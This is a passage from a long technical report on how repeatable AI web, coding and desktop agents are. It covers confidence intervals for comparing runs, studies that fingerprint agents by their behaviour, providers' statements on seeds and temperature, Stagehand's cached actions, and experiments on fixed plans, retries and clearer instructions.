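3. For two groups of three runs, the standard error has to be multiplied by 2.78, which gives a margin of 3.6 points.

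The interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the plain agent is probably better on these tasks, but three runs each are not quite enough to rule out a tie. If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, five runs each would narrow the interval to 0.7–5.3 points, and ten to 1.5–4.5. With one run each, the interval could not be calculated from the overall scores, because a single score does not show how much scores vary.

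Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation itself. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents, notes this about its own results. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.9 points measured from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 12. *ORAgentBench* (2026) therefore presents its standard deviations from three runs as descriptions rather than confidence intervals.

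The interval above covers only reruns of the same agents on the same 187 tasks. Someone choosing an agent usually also wants to know how it would do on other shopping tasks. More runs help little with that, because the 187 tasks may happen to suit one agent. Even if every task always had the same outcome, a score of 48% on 187 tasks would have a margin of error of about 7 points as an estimate for similar tasks, and only adding more tasks could reduce it.

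Pairing, which means giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task, can reduce the margin of error without adding tasks. Suppose agent A solves 100 of 200 tasks and agent B solves 90, a lead of 5 points for A. If each agent had attempted a different set of 200 tasks, the margin of error on that lead would be 9.8 points, because one set might have been easier. Suppose instead that they attempted the same set, and both solved 80 tasks, neither solved 90, only A solved 20 and only B solved 10. The margin then falls to 5.3 points, because only the 30 tasks on which they differ affect the lead.

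With several runs, the researcher can find each agent's success rate on each task, subtract one from the other, and calculate the interval from those differences. Counting three runs of 187 tasks as 561 separate tasks would make the interval too narrow, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Comparisons need extra care when agents save material between tasks, because one early mistake can affect many later results in the same run.

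Showing that an agent is reliable on a single task takes many more runs than comparing two agents' averages. If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten successes in a row, the upper limit is 26%. To show that the agent fails less than 10% of the time, a researcher would need 29 successes in a row.

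## Do agents from different providers differ in consistency?

Agents from different providers (companies that supply a model or a finished agent, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) probably differ in consistency, but the evidence does not support a ranking. No published study appears to compare providers' web agents on path determinism, loop depth and variation in results. The closest study compared how steadily six agents timed their requests, typed and moved the mouse. Each commercial agent in it paired a different model with a different harness, so either could explain the differences between them.

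### Six agents on one website

Kang and colleagues tested whether a website can identify the agent visiting it. They built a site that recorded page requests, clicks, key presses and mouse movements, and sent each agent through it 30 times. Three of the seven pages had a field for an email address. The others had a scrolling panel with a button at the bottom, a button that appeared only when the mouse was over a panel, a quiz question, and a button whose confirmation message took 1.5 to 3 seconds to appear.

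| Agent | Model | What stood out over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 5 | Fast, with steady timing and steady interactions |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Slow, with steady timing |
| ChatGPT | GPT-6.1 Sol | Timing varied widely, but interactions were steady |
| AutoGen | GPT-5.4-mini | Long pauses between actions, and speed varied widely |
| Browser Use | GPT-5.4-mini | Fast, but speed varied between runs and interactions varied most |
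| Skyvern | GPT-5.4-mini | Steady interactions, with almost no key presses |

Seven of ChatGPT's 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. The paper suggests that the agent was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. A busy server could also be the cause, especially if the slow runs happened close together. If 7 in 30 is the true rate, a three-run test would miss the slow runs 45% of the time, and a five-run test would miss them 26% of the time.

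ChatGPT was consistent in what it did on the page, pressing about the same number of keys and moving the mouse about the same distance in each run, but not in how long it took to finish.

Browser Use varied most in its key presses and mouse movements. Kang and colleagues suggest that its reference to a box sometimes went stale (see the second section), so it filled in the box wrongly and had to redo it. The model may also have made different choices from run to run.

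These are counts of events, so they can hide differences in content. Two runs with 50 key presses each may have entered different email addresses. Skyvern's steady key-press count is even less informative because Skyvern inserts text without pressing keys, so the count would stay near zero even if the text were different every time.

Some timing differences may come from the machines that ran the agents. Browser Use and Skyvern preferred a different encryption method from the other four agents, and the paper attributes this to the machines that hosted them. A faster machine or network connection could make an agent look quicker or steadier than it would elsewhere.

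The experiment also left the agents little room to vary in the ways that matter most here. The prompt fixed the order of the pages and told the agents to move on after one interaction, so an agent that followed it could not choose its path or get stuck in a long loop. The researchers did not define success on each page because they wanted to record natural behaviour, so the runs do not show how much results vary.

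### The missing clicks on the last page

Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the task on the last page, a button with a delayed message, in all 30 runs. If this is accurate, it is the most consistent behaviour in the study. An agent with a 90% chance of skipping the task on each run would have only about a 4% chance of skipping it in all 30.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to how the agents plan. They say these four list all the addresses before they start, which makes the last one the easiest to drop. AutoGen and Browser Use plan one step at a time, and both used the button.

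But the site's request records suggest that the four agents did open the last page. The site recorded 210 page loads for each agent, exactly seven per run. An agent that skipped the last page in every run would have made only 180, unless it loaded other pages twice.

The agents may have opened the page and done nothing, or they may have clicked the button and the site failed to record it. The recording script stored events in the browser and sent them when the page closed or went out of view, or when more than 5,000 had built up. On the first six pages, moving to the next page triggered the sending. No page followed the last one, so if the harness shut down the browser abruptly, the clicks might never have reached the server. Either explanation would produce the same result in all 30 runs, and a screen recording would show which is right.

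### Model or harness?

AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern behaved differently even though all three used GPT-5.4-mini. Browser Use's interactions varied far more than Skyvern's, and AutoGen paused longest between actions. Of the three, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that was hidden until the mouse reached it. Because the model was the same, these differences must come from the harness or from settings and machines that differed along with it.

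In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) traced some of the agents' habits to the harness's code. They ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each, divided equally between booking a flight, shopping and replying to a forum post. Browser Use's harness is written to clear each text box before typing in every run, whatever the model decides. The browser registers each clearing as an extra change, so Browser Use produced about twice as many changes as the other agents on the flight-booking form.

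Agents from the same provider can also behave differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, while its Atlas browser inserted text without pressing any keys. A difference between an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic one may therefore reflect the specific products more than the companies.

If two products differ in both model and harness, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in consistency comes from the model and how much from the harness. Suppose one company sells model A in harness X, and another sells model B in harness Y. The table lists invented scores for pairwise exact match, the share of pairs of runs that follow the same path.

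| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A customer can test only the products on sale, which score 0.8 and 0.3. In the full table, changing the model accounts for 0.2 of this gap and changing the harness for 0.3. If model B scored 0.7 in harness Y instead of 0.3, A would be more consistent in one harness and B in the other, so any comparison of the two models would have to name the harness.

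The same problem affects Banerjee and Raichura's comparison of coding agents, in which Claude and GPT-4o scored far higher than Llama. All three Llama agents ran in the same harness, SWE-agent, so the researchers do not attribute the gap to the models alone. For tool-using agents, *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a harness became perfectly reproducible in all four test conditions after the researchers added a check that rejected badly formed plans.

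### Recognising a model by its habits

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which showed them only screenshots. The researchers described each run by 41 features, such as the average pause between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and the share of clicks that landed on links. They then trained a classifier to predict which model produced a run.

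The paper scores the guesses with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's runs and most of the runs it assigns to that model came from it. Random guessing among 14 models would score about 7%.

| Model | Wikipedia questions (2WikiMultiHop) | Wikipedia questions (FRAMES) | Amazon shopping (WebShop) | Amazon shopping (DeepShop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.5% | 78.5% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
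| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 68.7% | 66.2% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2% | 75.2% | 71.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.1% | 52.7% | 71.1% | 74.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 96.1% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 79.4% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 96% is for Seed-2.0-Lite on the first set of questions. The average is lower but still about ten times chance, so models have patterns of behavior that carry over from one task to another.

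These scores do not measure consistency on a repeated task, because each model attempted each task only once. A model that always waited eight seconds before its first click but opened different pages every time would be easy to recognise, even though its path determinism would be low. Two models that always took the same path at the same speed would be consistent but impossible to tell apart.

Long, irregular pauses can make an agent distinctive. When Kang and colleagues gave a classifier only the timing of requests, it recognised ChatGPT better than any of the other five agents, with an F1 of 0.95, even though ChatGPT's timing varied most.

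Banerjee and Raichura measured how consistently coding agents behave across different tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task. The Llama agents scored 0.07–0.09 across tasks but 0.31–0.35 on repeated attempts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.77 across tasks but only 0.56 on repeated attempts. The repeated-attempt scores cover only tasks with at least three attempts, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an agent's consistency across tasks is a poor guide to how closely two runs of one task will match.

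A model's habits also depend on the website. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on Wikipedia and tested it on Amazon, its average F1 fell to 30%, and it fell to 26% when they trained on Amazon and tested on Wikipedia. Even on the same site, F1 was only 41–56% when they trained on one set of tasks and tested on the other.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. The researchers ran six of the models on two of the task sets in a second harness, Browser Use, which supplies HTML text as well as screenshots. A classifier trained to recognise the models scored 0.80–0.83 when tested on the same harness and 0.10–0.21 when tested on the other. Guessing among the six would score about 0.17.

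Models can keep some of their habits in a new harness even when a classifier trained in another harness no longer recognises them. Suppose a classifier learns that one model pauses for five seconds between clicks and another for eight. If the new harness adds four seconds to every pause, both rules fail, although the second model is still three seconds slower. When the researchers trained one classifier on runs from both harnesses, it scored 0.74–0.81 on each, so the models were still recognisable to a classifier that had already seen them in that harness.

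The software that served the model mattered less. The researchers ran three downloadable, open-weight models on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on runs from one program scored 0.83–0.84 on runs from the other, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

In a test with four models, a classifier trained on runs with the original shopping instructions scored 0.92. Its score fell to 0.44 when the researchers told the agents to begin with one short search, inspect the results in order and avoid returning to pages. Researchers comparing providers would therefore have to give every agent the same instructions.

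### Comparing models in the same harness

The best figures for browsing agents come from the WebArena study in the previous section, which ran the same plain agent with three models. On the simulated shop, GPT-5.4-mini had the most tasks with mixed results and Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest. All three models used the same harness and website, so the difference probably comes from the models or the companies that served them.

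The share of mixed tasks was 7 percentage points higher with GPT-5.4-mini than with Gemini 3 Flash, but this difference could still be chance. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 14.2 points. Comparing the models task by task might narrow that interval. Even a clear difference would apply only to these two models. GPT-5.4-mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so its results are weak evidence about the company's largest ones.

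On live websites, Yang and colleagues repeated their test with only two of their six models. They explain that repeating it with all six would have taken millions of browser steps, each with its own call to a model. The amount of computation required is probably one reason nobody has published a full comparison by provider.

Llama's sequences of actions varied most in both Yagubyan's tool-calling study and Mehta's search study. The model may not be the only reason, because in Mehta's study Llama ran on Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, while OpenAI and Anthropic served their own models. A later section covers repeated desktop runs with GPT-5, Claude and Kimi models.

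An agent's success rate can also affect how consistent it looks compared with its rivals. *Unsatz* (2026) shows this in a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds. Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted 80 worlds three times each and got the same outcome every time on 68 of them, but on 58 of those 68 it failed all three times.

GPT and Claude, the two strongest agents in that test, repeated a smaller set of 20 worlds. The variance between their attempts was 0.125, compared with an average of 0.054 for Gemini and DeepSeek. *Unsatz* attributes the higher variance to GPT and Claude's success rates, which were near one half, where outcomes can vary most. Ranking the agents by outcome consistency alone would therefore have put GPT and Claude below Gemini and DeepSeek, the two cheapest.

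The choice of tasks can also obscure differences between providers. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, a customer-service test with a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that can require browsing. The number of steps and tool calls varied noticeably more on GAIA, as expected when agents deal with changing web pages. In the hardest Wikipedia games that Ziomek and colleagues ran, nearly all models revisited a page more than 80% of the time, regardless of provider.

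At the other extreme, very easy tasks hide differences between agents. All seven agents in Wang and colleagues' study completed all three tasks, so their success rates cannot show which is most reliable.

### Separating provider, model, harness and website

Records of ordinary use cannot settle whether agents from different providers differ in consistency, because people may bring different questions to different services. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) collected sessions from more than 600 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with a record of every search. These sessions show how the services handle real requests, but a difference in search behaviour between services could come from their users.

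A controlled study could run two models from each of three providers in the same three open-source harnesses, on five tasks from each of four simulated websites. Repeating every combination 30 times, the minimum that Yagubyan recommends, would require 10,800 runs. At 15 steps per run, that is about 162,000 steps, which is expensive but far below the millions that Yang and colleagues faced.

Each comparison would hold everything else fixed:

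- To measure the effect of the harness, compare the same model in different harnesses.
- To measure the effect of the model, compare different models in the same harness.
- To look for an effect of the provider, check whether two models from one company resemble each other more than they resemble models from other companies.
- To measure the effect of the servers, run one open-weight model through several hosting companies.
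- To find out how much the website matters, check whether the ranking of agents stays the same on all four sites.

The effect of the provider would be the hardest to estimate. Each model belongs to only one company, and with two models from each company, one unusual model could make the whole company look inconsistent. Adding more models would help more than adding more runs, because even thousands of extra runs would still cover only the same six models.

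Commercial agents could take part as additional entries. If OpenAI's own agent and an open-source harness used the same model version, any difference between them would have to come from the harness or the settings. The comparison would not work if OpenAI offered the model only inside its own product.

The order of the runs also matters. If researchers tested Claude on Monday and Gemini on Tuesday, a busy server or an update could look like a difference between the models. Running the agents in random order, from the same kind of machine, would spread these effects across all of them. *Unsatz* took a similar precaution by sending each repeat for GPT and Claude through the same service as the first attempt, either the provider's own or OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models. Researchers would also have to check that each service applies the temperature they request, which was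 a problem in Mehta's test of Gemini 3 Pro.

The results should include each agent's success rate on each task. They should also include separate scores for path, loop depth, outcome and time, because an agent like ChatGPT can be consistent on one of these and inconsistent on another.

A smaller project could use existing data from Wang and colleagues, who ran each agent about 333 times on each of three tasks and say they have released all their materials. If the recordings preserve the order of clicks and pages, someone could calculate how often each agent followed the same path and how deeply it looped. This would compare seven finished products, so it couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but it would give the first figures for path determinism in web agents from several providers.

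## Do agents behave as deterministically as claimed?

Agents mostly do not behave deterministically, but the companies that run the models rarely claim that they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn developers that the same request can produce different replies. The makers of browser tools and test websites make firmer claims, which often hold for a recorded list of clicks or for the website, but not for the agent's decisions.

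Stated determinism is what a provider, framework developer, researcher or agent says about how repeatable an agent's behaviour is. Before checking such a statement, a reader has to know whether it covers the agent's text, actions, path or outcome.

### What model providers promise

Developers who use OpenAI's Chat Completions interface can send a seed with each request. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, and adds, "Determinism is not guaranteed." OpenAI has also deprecated the seed, which usually means developers should stop relying on it.

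Each reply comes with a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the numerical set-up of its servers, which it expects to do a few times a year. OpenAI warns of a small chance that replies will differ even if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the replies as "(mostly) deterministic", but Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, calls variation under the same conditions "not uncommon".

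These statements cover single replies, not whole runs. If each reply has a 1% chance of differing from the usual one, a 15-step run has a 14% chance of containing at least one unusual reply, though often only the wording would differ.

Anthropic warned in its September 2025 API reference that "even with temperature of 0.0, the results will not be fully deterministic". Cohere, another model provider, instead tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, and warns only that later updates to the model may break this.

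A seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding described in the second section. On a busy server, Cohere can keep its promise only if its software also controls the rounding, or if near-ties between tokens are very rare. A customer could check by sending the same long request a few hundred times at different hours. One different reply would disprove the promise. If 300 replies were all identical, that would suggest that fewer than about 1% of replies differ.

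### Models without a temperature setting

Users can no longer set the temperature to zero on several current models. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature from any request that uses reasoning, and two of its models always reason. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that setting a temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

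| Model | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Doing so can cause an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |

The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an inference. In November 2026, Anthropic noted that text from this model might lack a watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, so the model must still accept non-default temperatures.

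Developers may not be able to set a seed either. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface, and a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that this interface has no seed setting. If that is right, developers who build web agents on Astra's tool calling can fix neither the temperature nor the random draws. Experiments that ran older models at temperature zero would then have used a setting that these developers cannot choose.

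### Settings that do not take effect

Even when a model accepts a temperature, the developer's choice may not reach it. Agno, a framework for building agents, had a bug that made it ignore a temperature of zero. It checked whether the developer had set a temperature by testing whether the number counted as true, and Python counts zero as false. Claude therefore used its default of about 1.0, the highest temperature Anthropic allowed.

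In *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), Agno announced a fix that makes its software pass a temperature setting of zero to Claude. Claude's replies can still vary at that setting, and Anthropic does not promise the deterministic output mentioned in the title.

OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. A researcher could therefore report results "at temperature zero" in good faith when the model never used that setting. Mehta's misleading first result for Gemini 3 Pro had a similar cause.

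A quick check is to ask the model to name a random city 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the temperature setting probably has no effect.

### Hosted models at temperature zero

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, tested whether providers' models give the same output each time under settings that should make them deterministic. They ran five models on eight kinds of task, ten times each. The models answered single requests rather than acting as agents.

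Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave the same outputs or the same accuracy every time across the tasks. The gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%. The best case presumably counts a question as correct if any of the ten replies was right (pass@10), and the worst case only if all ten were (pass^10). The 15% and 70% figures are maximums, so the typical variation was smaller.

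The study reports two agreement rates. The first is the share of questions on which all the replies match exactly. The second is the share on which the answers match after a program extracts them from the replies. If all ten replies choose option B but explain it differently, the question counts only towards the second rate.

Both rates are strict. Even if each reply independently had a 99% chance of giving the usual answer, all ten would agree on only about 90% of questions.

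### Coding agents at temperature zero

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a much larger test with coding agents. They combined three models with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, to make six agents. Each agent tried to repair 500 reported faults in real software, and automatic tests checked the repairs. Each agent attempted the full set ten times at its model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 runs.

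The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | At recommended temperature | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
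| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The variation grew for four of the six agents and stayed the same for two. The growth could be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the increase is not statistically clear even if we pool all six agents. But the results rule out a large reduction in variation. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run.

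These figures also suggest that many tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means that two runs have different outcomes on about 22% of them.

The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own servers, so provider updates cannot explain all of this. Rounding is a likely cause, and timing in the software environment may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two.

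Bjarnason and colleagues also found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. They compared the full record of each run, including the text that tools returned, so a different time printed in a test report would count as a divergence even if the agent made the same decisions.

Removing the random draws by setting the temperature to zero did not make the results steadier, possibly because the runs were long. If nearly every pair of long runs diverges at some point, temperature zero may only delay the divergence, and after that the outcome depends on how many ways the task can go wrong.

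### Web agents at temperature zero

The WebArena study described earlier provides the best evidence on browsing agents. Its plain agent ran at temperature zero, yet up to 19% of the tasks on the simulated shop had mixed results. The shop was a fixed copy, so new products and advertisements cannot be the reason. The remaining possible causes are rounding, page timing, data left over from earlier tasks, and the service failing to apply the temperature setting.

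*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on live websites, with the temperature set to zero for three of the four models. The paper states that agents still took different trajectories on the same task. It attributes this to small differences in the model's text that build up over a long chain of reasoning, and to changes in the websites, such as a different advertisement on each visit.

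The researchers therefore judged runs by checkpoints that every successful path must pass. One task was to add all the extra content for the game Dota 2 to a basket on Steam, an online games shop. The agent had to open Steam's site, load the game's page and click the button that adds everything, but what it did between those steps did not affect the score. This made the scoring less sensitive to the agent's path, without assuming that the agent would take the same path each time.

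In some settings, agents run at temperature zero take the same path every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did in Mehta's later study. But the search agents in that study had far fewer choices than an agent on a shopping site.

### Test websites that researchers call deterministic

When researchers call a web benchmark deterministic, they often mean that its websites are deterministic. Chung and colleagues use the word this way for WebStep, which has 1,800 tasks on the ten rule-based sites described in the second section.

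The site is deterministic by design, which is easy to check by replaying a stored list of actions. Chung and colleagues replayed a correct solution to each task in their automatic tests. One replay confirms that the task is solvable. Repeating it and reaching the same states each time would also confirm that the site is deterministic.

An agent at temperature zero can still behave differently from run to run on such a site, even though the first page is identical each time. Rounding on a shared server can change the model's reply to that page, and a different reply can change the pages that follow.

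In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment, the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. An agent that writes only a short command at each step might therefore produce the same output when rerun much more often than one that writes a page of reasoning first, although one prompt is weak evidence for this.

With batch-invariant inference, the argument would hold for a whole run if the hardware stayed the same, someone reset the site before each run, and the harness always captured the page at the same stage of loading. Few customers of a commercial agent can arrange any of this.

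### Stagehand's cached actions

Stagehand, a framework for controlling a browser with a mix of ordinary code and model calls, describes its cached actions as deterministic. The first time it receives an instruction such as "click the login button", a model chooses an element on the page. Stagehand stores the action with a selector, a short description that lets the browser find the element again. The next time it receives the same instruction at the same page address, it repeats the stored action without calling the model.

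It can also store a whole workflow. If an agent searches for a laptop and adds the first result to the basket, a second run repeats those actions in the same order. The claim is sound for actions and paths, but the second run is replaying a recording. The model makes no decisions during the replay, so the match does not show that the model would decide the same way again.

What happens after a page changes depends on the change:

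- If the shop renames the button, the stored selector fails. The framework then calls the model again, which finds a new selector, and saves it for later runs. The new choice can vary like any other reply.
- If the shop reorders its results, the selector for "first result" may still work but lead to a different product. Nothing fails, so the framework has no reason to call the model, and the agent repeats its actions exactly while buying the wrong thing.
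- If the shop puts a new session number in the address, a single stored action no longer matches. The framework calls the model as if it had never seen the page.

Stagehand calls its repair feature "determinism that adapts to changes". Strictly, a run that needs a repair is not deterministic, because what happens next depends on a new model call. Two computers with separate caches could also end up with different repairs. Changing the model, the tools or the system prompt invalidates the stored workflow, so upgrading the model starts a new recording.

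Stored workflows can contain variables. A workflow recorded for a "laptop" search is reused for "mouse", because the cache depends on the variable's name and not its value. This works if both searches lead to similar pages. It could fail if buyers must choose a memory size for a laptop but not for a mouse.

Stagehand suggests testing determinism by extracting a product title twice, then checking that the two results match and that the second came from the cache. This test shows that the cache works. To measure how repeatable the agent is without caching, a developer would have to clear the cache between runs and compare the model's actions.

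The framework also guarantees that extracted data will match a format the developer specifies, or that the program will report an error. It doesn't guarantee that the data will be correct or the same on every run. For example, if the format requires a price as a number, 79 and 97 both pass.

### Asking an agent how repeatable it is

If a user asks an agent whether it would do the same thing again, there are reasons to doubt the answer. The agent normally has no record of its other runs and cannot see how busy the provider's servers are. It could still make a useful guess from the task, since "open the returns policy" leaves less room for variation than "find a nice jacket".

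The way to test this is to collect the agent's predictions and then rerun the tasks:

1. Choose about 50 tasks, some with one obvious route and some with many.
2. Before any run, ask the agent in a separate conversation how often two attempts would follow the same path, and how often an attempt would succeed. A separate conversation prevents the question from influencing the run.
3. Ask the same question several times, because the prediction may vary too.
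4. Run each task 30 times from a fresh start, with the same harness and settings.
5. Compare the predictions with the measured pairwise exact match and success rate.

The agent's predictions are useful only if they are more accurate than a simple guess. Suppose the agent always follows the same path on one task, but only 20% of pairs of runs match on another. If it predicts 90% for both, it misses by 10 and 70 points, an average of 40. Guessing 60% for both would also miss by an average of 40 points, so the agent's predictions would be no more accurate than that guess.

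A second model should also predict the agent's behaviour. If its predictions are as accurate as the agent's own, the agent is judging how difficult or ambiguous the task is and has shown no special knowledge of itself. With 30 runs per task, the margin of error for a single task is about 18 percentage points either way at a 60% success rate, so the comparison should use all 50 tasks together.

### Which claims hold, and at which level

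Each claim examined here covers either a level below the final outcome or only one part of the system. None covers getting the same outcome on a live shopping site, which is what someone buying a jacket needs.

| Claim | What it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The same seed gives mostly the same reply (OpenAI) | Text of one reply | The settings and servers must stay the same, and exceptions remain |
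| The same seed gives the same tokens in consecutive requests (Cohere) | Text of one reply | The rounding must also repeat, or never change the top-ranked tokens |
| Temperature zero makes an agent deterministic | Text, actions, path and outcome | Needs controlled rounding, a fixed site and steady page timing; fails in ordinary use |
| A test website is deterministic (Chung and colleagues) | The site's response to an action | Each run must start from the same state |
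| A cached workflow repeats its actions (Stagehand) | Actions and path | The stored selectors must still work, and the configuration must not change |

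## What makes an agent more repeatable, and does it then succeed more often?

Developers can make an agent more repeatable by removing its random choices, giving it a fixed plan or allowing it only one action at each step. This doesn't always make it succeed more often, because it can repeat mistakes as well as correct actions. In the most detailed set of experiments, removing randomness made two desktop agents more reliable and a third less reliable. Feedback after a failure and clearer instructions helped more, mostly because they let agents solve more tasks.

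### Removing randomness from desktop agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, some of which take place in a browser. GPT-5, running in a harness called Agent S3, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once (pass@10) but only about 36% every time (pass^10), so it solved about 42% in some runs and failed them in others.

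The researchers then changed one thing at a time, ran each task three times in each setting, and compared the settings task by task. They began with three small open-weight models. Setting the temperature to zero removed the random draws, and batch-invariant inference removed the effect of other users' requests on rounding. In another setting, each model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and all its runs followed that plan.

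| Model | Setting | Average success | Success in all three runs (pass^3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Random sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% | 10.7 |
| | Temperature zero | 29.3% | 16.6% | 12.7 |
| | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% | 9.4 |
| OpenCUA | Random sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1 |
| | Temperature zero | 25.9% | 18.0% | 7.9 |
| | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% | 7.4 |
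| UI-TARS-1.5 | Random sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% | 10.1 |
| | Temperature zero | 29.0% | 20.5% | 8.5 |
| | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% | 9.5 |

At temperature zero, the number of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose by about 20 for both OpenCUA and UI-TARS but fell by 20 for Qwen. Qwen ran in a different harness from the other two, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

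The last column shows how much the outcomes still varied. If an agent and its desktop were both deterministic, every task would succeed either three times or never, and the difference would be zero. Most of the difference remained at temperature zero, and for Qwen it grew slightly. If batch-invariant inference worked as intended, rounding cannot explain the remaining variation. Screenshots taken at slightly different moments could explain it, and so could parts of the harness that these settings did not control.

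With a fixed plan, Qwen recovered almost all of its loss, OpenCUA barely changed, and UI-TARS lost most of its gain. The paper reports that UI-TARS gained a net 14 reliable tasks with a fixed plan compared with random sampling, but the change in pass^3 corresponds to only about six. A plan based on the first screenshot relies on guesses about what later screens will look like.

The researchers also tested whether larger models stay reliable when the desktop looks different. They changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar that holds the program icons). Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs on the usual desktop, but 55.7% when two of the three runs used a changed one. GPT-5's rate fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. A web agent could face similar changes whenever a site's owner updates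 the design.

### How a fixed choice can lock in a failure

At temperature zero, an agent takes its most likely action even if that action is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Suppose a task depends on one choice between two buttons, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. With random sampling, the agent succeeds in 60% of runs and has a 22% chance of succeeding in three runs out of three. At temperature zero, it always succeeds. If the right button has a probability of 0.4 instead, the agent succeeds in 40% of runs with random sampling and in none at temperature zero.

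This example cannot fully explain Qwen's result. A task that succeeds 40% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 6% of the time, so failing such tasks every time would lower pass^3 only slightly. The drop could be much larger if randomness normally helps an agent recover from mistakes.

In the earlier dead-button example, an agent had a 10% chance of trying something else after each click. Three runs would all escape within 20 steps 68% of the time. An agent that always takes the most likely action could keep clicking the button until the step limit. Yu and colleagues' text-game experiment supports this explanation, because their looping agent succeeded more often when they forced it to take its next-best action.

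Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent without randomness is less able to adapt to small variations on the screen, and so more likely to fail when they occur. They did not measure whether Qwen looped more at temperature zero, so the exact cause remains unknown.

### Clearer instructions, retries and plans

An instruction can have several reasonable meanings. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could refer to the open document or to every future document. An agent that changes the wrong setting fails, even if it carries out its own interpretation perfectly.

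The researchers tried three remedies with larger models. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, with only a message that the task failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
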